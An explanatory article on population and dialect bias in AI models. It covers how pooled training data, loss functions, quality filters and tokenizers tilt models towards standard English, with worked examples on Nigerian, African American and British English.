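# Population bias in what AI models treat as correct output

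## What it means for a model to have a standard of correct output

Population bias in an AI model is a mismatch between what the model treats as right or good and what is right or good for some of its users. It arises because developers train models on text, pictures, recordings and judgments from many people, and some groups supply far more of that material than others. Chatbots, automatic graders, speech recognisers and image generators can all have it.

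Suppose a manager in Lagos asks a chatbot to make a memo more professional. The memo says: "I have reminded the vendors severally that we need qualitative materials. Let us rub minds on Friday." The chatbot returns: "I have reminded the vendors several times that we need high-quality materials. Let's meet on Friday to discuss."

The memo is invented, but its vocabulary is real. Engineering News' *You can say 'next tomorrow' and it's correct English* (2020) lists "severally" and "to rub minds" (to consult) among 29 Nigerian words and phrases that the Oxford English Dictionary had just added. *African Englishes in the Oxford English Dictionary* (Salazar, 2023) reports that the dictionary also includes "qualitative" in the sense "of high quality", with evidence from 1976. The edit is realistic too. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) reports that small open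 models made replacements of this kind in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English.

The rewrite would help a client in Chicago, where "qualitative" means "not numerical" and "severally", when people use it at all, means "separately". But the manager never mentioned Chicago, and the colleagues in Lagos know the words.

A population here is a group of people who share a language variety, culture, country or demographic trait that affects what counts as correct for them. Its members may still disagree about what is correct. Jowitt and Ugwuanyi (2025), in *Nigerian English research*, cite an estimate of over 178 million English speakers in Nigeria and describe a spectrum of opinion among Nigerians about their own English. Some consider distinctively Nigerian usages errors, while others consider them variations. A middle group holds that people will keep judging errors by a foreign standard until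 a local one is fully codified. A dictionary entry can therefore show that a usage is established, but not that everyone in the population, such as every employer, approves of it.

A model's standard of correct output is whatever the trained model treats as right or good. Nobody writes this standard down, so observers have to infer it from what the model does. A prototype is narrower than a standard. It is the typical example the model tends to produce when many outputs would be acceptable. For example, a model's standard may include both "programme" and "program", but its prototype may be the American spelling, so that it writes "program" whenever the user names no country.

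### Where the standard shows

A model's standard of correct output is easiest to see in the text it generates. Arowolo (2025), in *Nigerian Journalism at the Crossroads*, complains that AI tools are filling Nigerian news copy with "center", "color" and em dashes, although the country's official standard is British English. This is an opinion piece by a journalism lecturer and gives no counts. In Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, a published dialogue among sociolinguists, the linguist Christian Mair reports that models offer to write British English on request but fail to keep up even the spelling for more than a few paragraphs. This too is one person's experience, but British English is about as well documented as a variety can be, and models presumably do no better with less documented ones.

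A model can also score text that somebody else wrote. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. One item gave the models the line "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two possible continuations. Five of the six scored "I'm going to stay in my room" higher than "Imma stay in my room", even though the first line is in African American English and the higher-scoring continuation is in Standard American English, the variety that American schools teach and publishers use as the norm.

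A model's standard of correct output also shows in what it "corrects". Iker Erdocia, a contributor to the dialogue who works in Dublin, uses the Irish construction "avail of something". AI writing assistants flag it and propose "avail themselves of". Human reviewers flag it too.

Finally, a model's standard of correct output shows in what the model fails to recognise. Maria Kuteeva, another contributor, asked ChatGPT-4 to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research", which is Nigerian Pidgin, a different language. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher, got Pidgin from another chatbot with a similar request, and remarked that people confuse the two as well. These are single prompts, and ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, but the model seems to have associated the label "Nigerian English" with Pidgin rather than with the formal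 Nigerian English a manager would use in a memo.

A model can fail in one of these places and do well in another. The chatbot that edited the Lagos memo recognised "rub minds" well enough to replace it with an accurate paraphrase, so it would pass a comprehension test.

### How training gives a model its standard

Developers begin by collecting data, which for a language model is mostly text from the web. The result is pooled data, meaning examples from several populations combined in one training set without separate treatment. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott explains why no such collection is neutral. Drawing on a paper by the linguist Jack Grieve and colleagues, Trott describes a variety of language by who produces it (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). Any collection of texts represents some variety in this sense, even if its builders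 didn't choose one. If they took whatever text was available, they will not know which variety it represents.

The next stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to shrink this penalty across the whole collection. If "several times" follows "I have reminded him" a thousand times as often as "severally" does, the model will learn roughly that ratio. How rare "severally" is depends on each population's share of the data, and nothing in the procedure marks it as wrong.

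Labels depend on human judgment. Developers pay annotators to label data or judge outputs, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic or transcribing a recording. When annotators disagree, developers need a rule for combining their judgments into one label. Speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and image generators from pictures paired with captions, so much of what they learn depends on who wrote the transcripts or captions.

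Preference training then adjusts a language model towards outputs that people like. Usually, annotators see two answers to the same request and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that developers tell annotators to put correctness and consistency first, and that these instructions favour standard English even when the annotators speak something else. The argument is theoretical, and Ugwuanyi does not measure the effect.

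"Delve" is not distinctively Nigerian, although a popular story says ChatGPT overuses the word because Nigerian annotators taught it to. In a large news corpus, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023, as people took up AI writing tools. The rates were highest in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and lower in Nigeria and Ghana. Annotators may still have pushed the model towards the word, because the newspaper column that spread the story compared Nigerian *business* English only with that of England and the United States, and Nigeria could exceed both without having the highest rate in the world.

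Finally, the trained model supplies only probabilities, so software has to pick each token, add it to the text and repeat. Suppose the model gives "several times" a probability of 70%, "repeatedly" 29% and "severally" 1%, treating each phrase as a single token. Software that picks phrases in proportion to their probabilities will write "severally" in about one memo out of a hundred. With the same model, software that always picks the most likely phrase will never write it.

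Ugwuanyi thinks a standard enters at several of these stages, starting with data selection. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) looks for dialect bias at each stage, using texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect. It leaves the causal mechanisms to later experiments. Researchers can say where a gap appears more confidently than they can say which stage produced it.

### Two ideas older than machine learning

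In 1950 the US Air Force measured the bodies of its flying personnel, and engineers wanted to design for the average man. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels asked how many such men there were, using the records of 4,063 men and ten measurements useful for clothing. He added that cockpit measurements would have served equally well. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, which covers the middle 25 to 30% of the group. For height, that range was roughly 174 to 178 centimetres.

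Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were about average in height. Of those, 302 were also about average around the chest, and 143 of these had an average sleeve length as well. Each further measurement cut the group, to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and, after the tenth, zero.

This result is less surprising given the arithmetic. If the ten measurements were independent, Daniels's counts imply that about one man in 350,000 would pass all ten. Body measurements are somewhat correlated, so 143 men remained after three measurements, compared with about 82 expected by chance, but none passed all ten.

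Daniels did not rule out using one design for a varied group. A doorway 6 feet 1 inch high lets 95% of the men through upright, and its height is no disadvantage to shorter men. A jacket, however, can be too big as well as too small. A language model can hold many varieties at once instead of averaging its training examples, but when it has to return one memo, its choice is likely to suit some populations very well and others badly. A jacket made for the average airman would have fitted nobody properly.

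The other idea comes from sociolinguistics. *The Ideology of the Standard Language* (Milroy, 2007) describes standardization as imposing uniformity on a class of things, such as electrical plugs or past tenses. Where speakers use two forms, the standard accepts only one. The choice is linguistically arbitrary. If "I seen it" had become the standard, "I saw it" would be the mistake. But Samuel Johnson's dictionary accepted both "soap" and "sope". Because no group of speakers ever becomes fully uniform, a standard language is "an idea in the mind rather than a fully achieved reality".

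Standard language ideology is the belief that this idealised form is the language itself, and that other forms are failed attempts at it. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) applies the concept to chatbots and stresses that no real community speaks the "standard" variety. Milroy thinks standards have some use. More people understand a standard than any local dialect, and he compares it to agreed weights and measures.

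Writing is much more uniform than speech, and language models learn mostly from writing, so they may well produce a uniform standard more consistently than any person does. Print also hides some variation. Salazar, who works on the Oxford English Dictionary, notes that editors in postcolonial countries still follow British or American norms, so new words in speech may never be published. A training set could therefore contain little Nigerian English even if it includes many Nigerian authors.

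Not every linguist accepts the theory. A page at the University of Pennsylvania objects that it assumes all languages standardize in the same way, and that its proponents offer little evidence that standardization is always domineering and hurtful, so they have an ideology of their own. The objection has some force against the theory's account of political history, but it doesn't affect the two points that matter for AI models: the choice among variants is linguistically arbitrary, and real speakers vary.

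### Which failures belong to this bias

A skewed standard is easy to confuse with two other problems, hostile stereotypes and factual errors. If the chatbot had inferred from the Lagos memo that its writer was badly educated, that would be a hostile stereotype. Such stereotyping does happen. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which dialect affected models' judgments about people's employability and criminality. If the chatbot had moved the meeting to Thursday, readers in Lagos and Chicago would agree that it had made an error. Replacing "rub minds" is neither hostile nor false, and it is harder to notice because the result reads well.

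Smith and colleagues likewise list defaulting to the standard variety, poorer service and stereotyped imitation as separate problems, though one output can show more than one. The abstract Kuteeva requested in Pidgin, for example, was not in that variety and also caricatured its speakers.

How to judge a gap between populations depends on the task. Some questions have one right answer for everyone. When researchers rewrote reasoning problems in African American English, nearly all the models they tried became less reliable, as Ugwuanyi recounts. The answers had not changed, so this is plain failure, and nobody needs a theory of dialect to say so. Sentiment is a little less tidy. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that models gave different labels to a tweet and its Standard American English version in 15 to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. People can argue about whether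 a given tweet is positive, but the label should not flip with the dialect. (Another model wrote the standard versions, so some of the flips may come from shifts in meaning.)

Other tasks have several right answers. "Rub minds" and "meet to discuss" are both correct, so an accuracy score can't be used to choose between them. The better choice for a memo depends on who will read it, which the model often can't know. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *AI systems are built on English*, calls the idea of one correct English a myth and asks who bears the consequences when an AI tutor fails to understand a Nigerian construction. Misunderstanding the construction is clearly a failure, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a tutor that understands it should recommend the American wording.

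Many real tasks are of both kinds. Someone marking a student's essay judges whether the argument holds, which does not vary by country, and whether the language is correct, which does. Asoro and Osunade write in *Development of a Nigerian English classification model* that most automatic essay graders are trained on native Standard English, misclassify valid Nigerian features and fail more students as a result. The student gets a single mark and cannot tell which judgment lowered it.

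## How fitting one model to pooled data weights groups by their share

The chatbot that edited the Lagos memo had no reliable information about who would read it. A model in training has a similar problem when two populations supply inputs that look alike but need different outputs. What it learns then depends on each population's allocation (its share of the training set) and on the loss (the formula that turns errors into a penalty).

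A hypothetical automatic grader has to learn how many marks to deduct for the word "gotten". In the training data, 80% of the essays came from schools that accept the word, so the correct deduction for them is 0. The other 20% came from schools that deduct 10 marks. If nothing in an essay shows which kind of school it came from, the grader has to deduct the same number of marks, *c*, from every essay that uses the word.

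### One output for two groups

Squared error, a common loss for numerical predictions, penalises each prediction by the square of its distance from the correct value. The average penalty over the pooled essays is

0.8c² + 0.2(10 − c)²

The slope of this curve is 2c − 4, which is zero at c = 2, so training moves the grader towards a deduction of 2, the mean of the pooled data. This deduction is 2 marks off for the majority, a penalty of 4, and 8 marks off for the minority, a penalty of 64. The average penalty is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16.

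No school in the data deducts 2 marks, so the grader is wrong about every essay. But always deducting 0 would raise the average penalty to 20, and always deducting 5 would raise it to 25. Deducting 5 would be equally wrong for both groups. Compared with deducting 2, it would cut the minority's penalty by 39 and raise the majority's by only 21, but the average would still rise because the majority has four times as many essays.

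*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that the loss over a whole population is the sum of the groups' losses, each multiplied by the group's share. Minimising this average therefore gives larger groups more weight, even if nobody programs in a preference for the majority. The effect on a small group can be extreme. If the minority were 5% instead of 20%, the best deduction would be 0.5, and the minority's squared error would be 361 times the majority's.

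Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best single forecast is the mean under squared error but the median under absolute error, which penalises a prediction by its distance from the correct value. For a deduction c between 0 and 10, the average absolute error is 0.8c + 0.2(10 − c), or 2 + 0.6c, which is lowest at c = 0, the majority's answer. The 0-1 loss gives a penalty of 1 for any wrong answer, however close. Deducting 0 is wrong for 20% of essays, deducting 10 is wrong for 80%, and deducting 2 is wrong for all of them, so the best output is again the majority's answer. Under either loss, a minority of 49% has no more influence on the output than a minority of 1%.

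Cross-entropy, the −log *p* penalty used to train language models, works differently because the model outputs a probability for each answer. If the model gives probability *q* to a deduction of 10 and 1 − *q* to a deduction of 0, the average penalty is −0.8 log(1 − *q*) − 0.2 log *q*. This is lowest when 0.8/(1 − *q*) = 0.2/*q*, which gives *q* = 0.2, so the model reproduces each answer's share of the data.

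| Loss | Best output | Penalty for the 80% | Penalty for the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 (the mean) | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Absolute error | 0 (the median) | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0-1 loss | 0 (the majority answer) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy (natural logarithm) | 0 with probability 80%, 10 with probability 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

The last row applies to language models in pretraining, which keep both "severally" and "several times" instead of averaging them. But a mixture still serves the minority worse than the majority, because everyone draws from the same one. If software samples from it, the majority gets its own answer 80% of the time and the minority 20% of the time. If software always takes the most likely answer, those figures become 100% and 0%.

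Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 80% with that change, so a developer who looks only at the average would see an improvement. (Sharpening after pretraining can push the mixture the same way.)

### When the input gives the group away

If each essay comes with the name of its school, the grader can deduct 0 from one group and 10 from the other, and every penalty in the table falls to zero. The groups' shares then no longer affect the best output. Even without the name, a spelling such as "colour" may be enough of a clue.

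Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, prove a general version of this for language models. Let λ_i be source i's share of the training data, and D_i(x) the probability that a passage from that source begins with the words x. The lowest possible cross-entropy comes from predicting the next token y with probability

p(y | x) = Σ w_i(x) · p_i(y | x), where w_i(x) is proportional to λ_i · D_i(x)

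Here p_i is the ideal prediction for source i alone. The weight w_i(x) is the probability that the passage came from source i, given how it begins. If all the sources begin their passages the same way, the weights equal the shares, as in the table. If the beginning identifies the source, that source gets all the weight.

Most real clues are somewhere in between. Suppose "colour" or a similar spelling appears in half of the essays from schools that deduct 10 marks, and in 1% of the others. For an essay with the clue, the weights are in the ratio 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.01, so the model gives the minority's answer a probability of 93%. For an essay without it, the ratio is 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.99, and the probability is 11%, down from 20% when the model used no clues. A model that uses clues well therefore helps the members of a minority whose inputs contain them, and serves the other members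 slightly worse.

This result describes an ideal model. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a paper on how language models handle unfamiliar instructions, notes that limited data, limited model capacity or imperfect optimisation can make a trained model depart from that ideal. It adds that cross-entropy does not constrain what a model does with inputs that have zero probability in the training data. If a dialect never appears in that data, the model's output for it depends on how the network generalises.

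Real models seem to fall short of ideal weighting. In the dishes example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the first line was a fairly strong clue to the dialect, yet most of the models still favoured the standard continuation. Perhaps the training data often mixes the two dialects, in which case the models' weighting could be close to ideal. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

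Belenki and colleagues also found that shares matter even when sources are easy to tell apart. They trained models with a billion parameters on a mostly English collection with seven sources, including Wikipedia, computer code and two general web crawls. A few words are usually enough to tell code from an encyclopedia. When they gave the seven sources equal shares instead of shares proportional to their size, the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 10.67 to 8.89 on Wikipedia and rose from 12.52 to 14.43 on Common Crawl, one of the web crawls. It also fell on the other four specialised sources and rose on the other web crawl. The experiments compared sources rather than populations, but the same limits on capacity and training time apply to dialects.

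### What a group's own examples are worth

A model that can tell two groups apart still has to learn what each one needs. Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula for how the loss on a group falls as the data grows:

loss = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

In this formula, n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, such as how many marks its schools deduct for "gotten". The constant σ² sets the size of this term, and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks as n_g grows. If p is 0.5, halving the term takes four times as many examples from the group. The second term, with its own constant τ² and exponent q, covers what the model can learn from any group's examples, such as how to recognise a sound argument. The last term, δ, is a floor that more data does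 not remove. It might come from random noise in the labels, or from inputs that lack the information needed for a correct answer.

If developers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero because other groups' data isn't used. If the groups don't differ in ways that matter for the prediction, σ is zero, and it doesn't matter which group supplies the data. Rolf and colleagues also work through a case in between, a linear model in which two groups share everything except a constant, like the 0 and the 10 here. A group's expected squared error is then the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g, plus a part that shrinks as the total n grows. The 1 gives the floor, and the 1/n_g comes from estimating the group's own constant.

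Suppose two groups have the same σ and p, with p at 0.5, and make up 80% and 20% of the data. The minority's first term is then twice the majority's. If developers collect ten times as much data with the same shares, both groups' first terms shrink by a factor of about three. The gap between them narrows, but the minority's term is still twice the majority's.

In practice, more training data may not narrow the gap between typical and atypical cases. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, found that vision models scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower on objects in unusual pairings, such as a skateboard with a cat instead of a person. The gap was 9.5 points for a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs and 11.0 for a similar one trained on two billion. These results are for objects, not people, and the two models' training data may differ in more than size.

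Under the law's assumptions, developers who care only about the average user should also allocate training data in proportion to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the *population*, because this minimises the average loss. With equal σ and p = 1, a group that makes up 20% of users should supply a third of the training data. Its share of the data is larger than its share of users because an extra example improves the model more for a group with less data. So a group's small size alone doesn't justify a small allocation.

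Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets, each split into two groups. The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but they had to let the exponents differ between groups. In one image task, where the groups were animals and vehicles, nearly all of the improvement came from a group's own examples. In a task that predicted book ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books, both the group's own examples and the total number of examples mattered.

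The individual parameters are much less reliable. The fitted floor for fantasy reviews was nearly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, while the floor for history reviews was 0.41. When the researchers used small pilot samples to choose the best allocation for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0 to 82% across ten random pilots.

The form of the law also wrongly implies that other groups' data can never hurt a group. In the grader example with no clues, adding majority essays hurts the minority, whose squared error is 25 with a 50% share and 64 with a 20% share, however many essays there are. Rolf and colleagues found a real case of harm in a collection of skin-lesion images from several studies. One study had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images were benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's score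 on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 means that the model ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one.

### When a group's share makes little difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that when a model does badly on a group, the training data must have contained too little of that group. They first trained models on a random subset of each dataset, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 11 versions of a second set. All versions were the same size, but a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They averaged nine runs for each share.

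The researchers used four datasets. One was handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green, which the model had to classify as odd or even. The other three were chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, and online comments that the model had to classify as toxic or not. They split these last three in many ways, for example by patients' sex and age, by the angle of the X-ray, or by whether a comment mentioned religion.

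To measure sensitivity, they fitted a straight line to accuracy on a group against the group's share of the fine-tuning set. On the three real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on the group is about 14 percentage points higher when the fine-tuning set contains only that group than when it contains none of it. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none of them. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on their images.

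The size of the effect depends on how much of the network can change. The steepest slope, averaged over a pair of groups, was 0.020 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer and 0.129 when they fine-tuned the whole network. Random splits provide a check on these figures because random groups should not differ systematically. With the whole network fine-tuned, the random split of the skin images had a slope of −0.010, so differences of that size on this dataset are probably noise. On the X-rays, the slope was 0.034 for the angle of the image, 0.004 for sex and −0.003 for race.

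A group's share of the first training set did not reliably predict its sensitivity. The correlation was close to zero for X-rays and skin lesions. For comments it was 0.59, in the direction the common assumption predicts, but it narrowly missed statistical significance with 12 groups. How badly the first model did on a group was a better predictor, with significant correlations for X-rays and comments but not for skin lesions.

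Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. According to the hypothesis, allocation matters when the pretrained model represents the groups separately. If the model represents men's and women's X-rays in much the same way, what it learns from one group carries over to the other, but it needs examples of both frontal and side views if it represents those differently.

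For example, a model that sorts the coloured digits into odd and even has to represent which digit it sees, but can ignore the colour. When the researchers reduced the share of digits below five, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply, and the same happened when they reduced the share of the higher digits. Changing the share of red or green digits had almost no effect. All these groups were equally common in the first training set, and the model had been equally accurate on them, so neither factor can explain the difference.

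They also prove a theorem that covers part of the hypothesis. It assumes a classifier with two possible labels and a fixed representation, so training changes only the final classification step. The two fine-tuning sets differ only in their allocations, and the test distribution stays the same. The theorem also assumes that, among inputs with the same label, the distributions of the two groups' representations differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Under these assumptions, the two fine-tuned models' accuracies on either group differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy.

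So when the separation is small, allocation can't matter much beyond its effect on overall accuracy. The theorem does not show that allocation matters whenever the separation is large. It is also hard to apply. The researchers estimated the distance for each number in the representation separately and took the average, which can understate the distance in the theorem. For skin lesions, where the test set was small, even random groups seemed so far apart that the limit on the accuracy difference was above 0.5.

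The case for the full hypothesis is therefore mostly empirical. On all three real datasets, groups with more separate representations were more sensitive to allocation, and this also held when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch. They also trained a model on X-rays to represent the groups more similarly. This cut the measured separation by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the flat slope might partly reflect a worse model. Alloula and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

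They also tried to fit Rolf and colleagues' scaling law to their own results, but the fits were unstable, and small changes in the data gave very different parameters. For one sex in the X-ray data, the estimate of τ was about 3,137 with a standard deviation of about 13,746. They explain that some groups did not improve at all as their allocation rose, which leaves no curve to fit. They therefore used straight lines, which can hide a threshold. Slopes at the extremes, between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100%, were on average about twice as steep as over the whole range, so going from no examples of a group to a few may matter more than going from a third of the data to half.

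A later study also suggests that equal shares have no special advantage. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 mixes of four groups for each of four datasets. Many unequal mixes matched the equal one on accuracy averaged over the groups, and some beat it. Rebalancing may therefore not require equal shares, but the result doesn't mean that any mix will work.

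Under-representation does not always cause the gap. Some groups lose nothing when their examples are removed from fine-tuning, and a group can do badly because its cases are harder or its labels are worse. But these experiments provide only limited evidence about dialects. In the main experiments, "0%" refers only to fine-tuning, and the models had already trained on a random sample that included every group. The groups in the comment data are defined by what the comments are about, such as religion or race, rather than by who wrote them. In the X-ray data, the correct answer to whether there is fluid around the lungs does not depend on who the patient is.

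In the "gotten" example, the schools disagree about which answer is right. The theorem's hypothesis can cover this case because it compares inputs that have the same label. If two groups gave opposite labels to identical comments, the comments one group called toxic would be the ones the other called harmless. The groups would then count as far apart, and the theorem would not usefully limit how much their shares matter.

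## How text collection, tokenization and pretraining favour the standard dialect

Suppose somebody writes on a personal blog, "My brother be working late, so he ain't never home for dinner." In African American English, "be working late" means that he regularly works late, not that he is working late now. In Standard American English, this would be "My brother usually works late, so he is never home for dinner."

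Before a language model can learn from this sentence, developers have to find the page it appears on and decide to keep it. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, and pretraining begins. The dialect version can do worse than the standard one at each step, though the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Who writes the training text

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues review who writes the usual sources for language models. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban. OpenWebText collects pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and 1% of its websites, led by the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post, supply 75% of its documents. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. These figures probably understate how rare African American English is in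 such sources, because a Black journalist at a national newspaper would normally write in the standard variety.

Even British English, which has its own dictionaries and newspapers, can be a clear minority in training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted uses of 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six training collections. For pairs that differ in spelling, the American form accounted for 73% of uses on Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books.

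*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 text collections for African American English. The detector flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of them, and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational pages. But the detector, which other researchers had built from tweets, is unreliable. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of the pages it had flagged in C4, a large web collection, and found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45% of them. The figure was lowest among the pages the detector had scored highest. Many of the wrongly flagged pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of African American English may therefore be even smaller, unless the detector also missed many documents that contain it.

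Much of the dialect text that remains in C4 is not ordinary usage. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some looked machine-made, and others were company marketing, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the flagged documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this material may learn an exaggerated version of the dialect, and its training data may contain few sentences like the one about the brother.

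### What filters remove

The simplest filters use lists of banned words. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word on their list. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, this removed about 37% of the pages flagged as African American English, compared with 8% of all pages. As intended, it also removed many texts that the native speakers considered offensive or stereotyped.

Word lists can also remove text *about* a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. Among these sentences, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. That figure may not hold for filtered text in general, because the researchers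 deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed.

To build a quality filter, developers choose reference texts they consider good and train a small classifier to distinguish them from random web pages, usually by their words and short phrases. The classifier then scores each new page by estimating the probability that it came from the reference texts. Developers don't give it a separate definition of quality, so a page scores well if its wording resembles the reference texts.

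OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Gururangan and colleagues made the first careful study of whose writing the filter favours. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as reference texts, and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers are useful because they are all one kind of publication, and a school's ZIP code links it to census data.

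Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A short, personal blog post would therefore score low in any dialect.

With the other factors held constant, a school in a wholly rural county would score about 7 points lower than one in a wholly urban county. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point rise in score, as was a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study did not measure dialect, and students at richer schools may also choose different subjects or get more editing.

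The scores were only weakly related to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the question the student answered affected the scores far more.

Newer filters often use different examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a filter from the DataComp-LM project whose examples are synthetic instruction-and-answer texts and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this filter ranked some well-written news at the very bottom, apparently because the text was not in question-and-answer form.

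Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including this one, on web pages in the two dialects. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so using a formal reference doesn't always bias a filter against the dialect.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The researchers again used the weak detector to find dialect pages, with a confidence threshold of 80%. In C4, native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the pages above that threshold as dialect. The rest included pages that a good filter should reject, such as a list of rappers' names. The standard-English pages were also about 54% longer on average, and some filters favour longer pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that a more recent type of classifier does too.

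Deas and colleagues also scored dialect texts whose origin they knew. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations than tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

A quality score can also affect how often a page is used in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, describes sorting web pages into 24 topics and dividing each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the tier sets how many times a page is repeated in training. Sorting by topic first should stop election articles from crowding out food articles, but a dialect page still competes with standard-English pages on the same topic. Suppose 1% of pages are in a dialect, all pages are equally long, and the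 filter discards none of them. If training uses each dialect page once and every other page twice, the dialect's share of the training text falls to about 0.5%.

Developers may not need to filter so strictly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* concludes that quality classifiers help by removing bad pages, not because the remaining pages resemble the references. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with a large enough model and enough training, an unfiltered web collection eventually gave better results than every filtered version. The comparison measured overall performance, so dialect speakers might gain more or less than other users.

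### Splitting words into tokens

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into one token. Common words end up as one token, while rarer words and spellings stay in pieces. In an example from *The Dialect Tax*, "building" might be one token, while "buildin'" is split into "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

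Across seven tokenizers, tweets in African American English needed on average seven more tokens per hundred words than their standard English rewrites, so they take slightly more computation to process. The blog sentence would probably need few extra tokens, because it mostly has ordinary words in unusual places.

Nayeem and Rafiei found a larger gap for British vocabulary, which took 13 to 19% more tokens than the American equivalents in nine tokenizers. Developers can also inherit such a gap. StableLM-2, a British model, split every word in the test the same way GPT-4 did.

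Text can have fewer tokens and still be harder for a model to predict. *The Dialect Tax* also used texts that software had converted from standard English into other dialects. The Indian and Singaporean versions typically had fewer tokens than the originals, perhaps because the conversion drops small words. Yet their perplexity per token was higher, at 4.0 times that of the originals for Indian English and 4.9 times for Singaporean English, compared with 3.1 times for African American English.

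To test whether the splits cause wrong answers, the study gave nine models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with the text split into single characters, so that "building" and "buildin'" each became eight tokens. The accuracy gap between the dialects should have closed if the usual splits caused it, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's internal state at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

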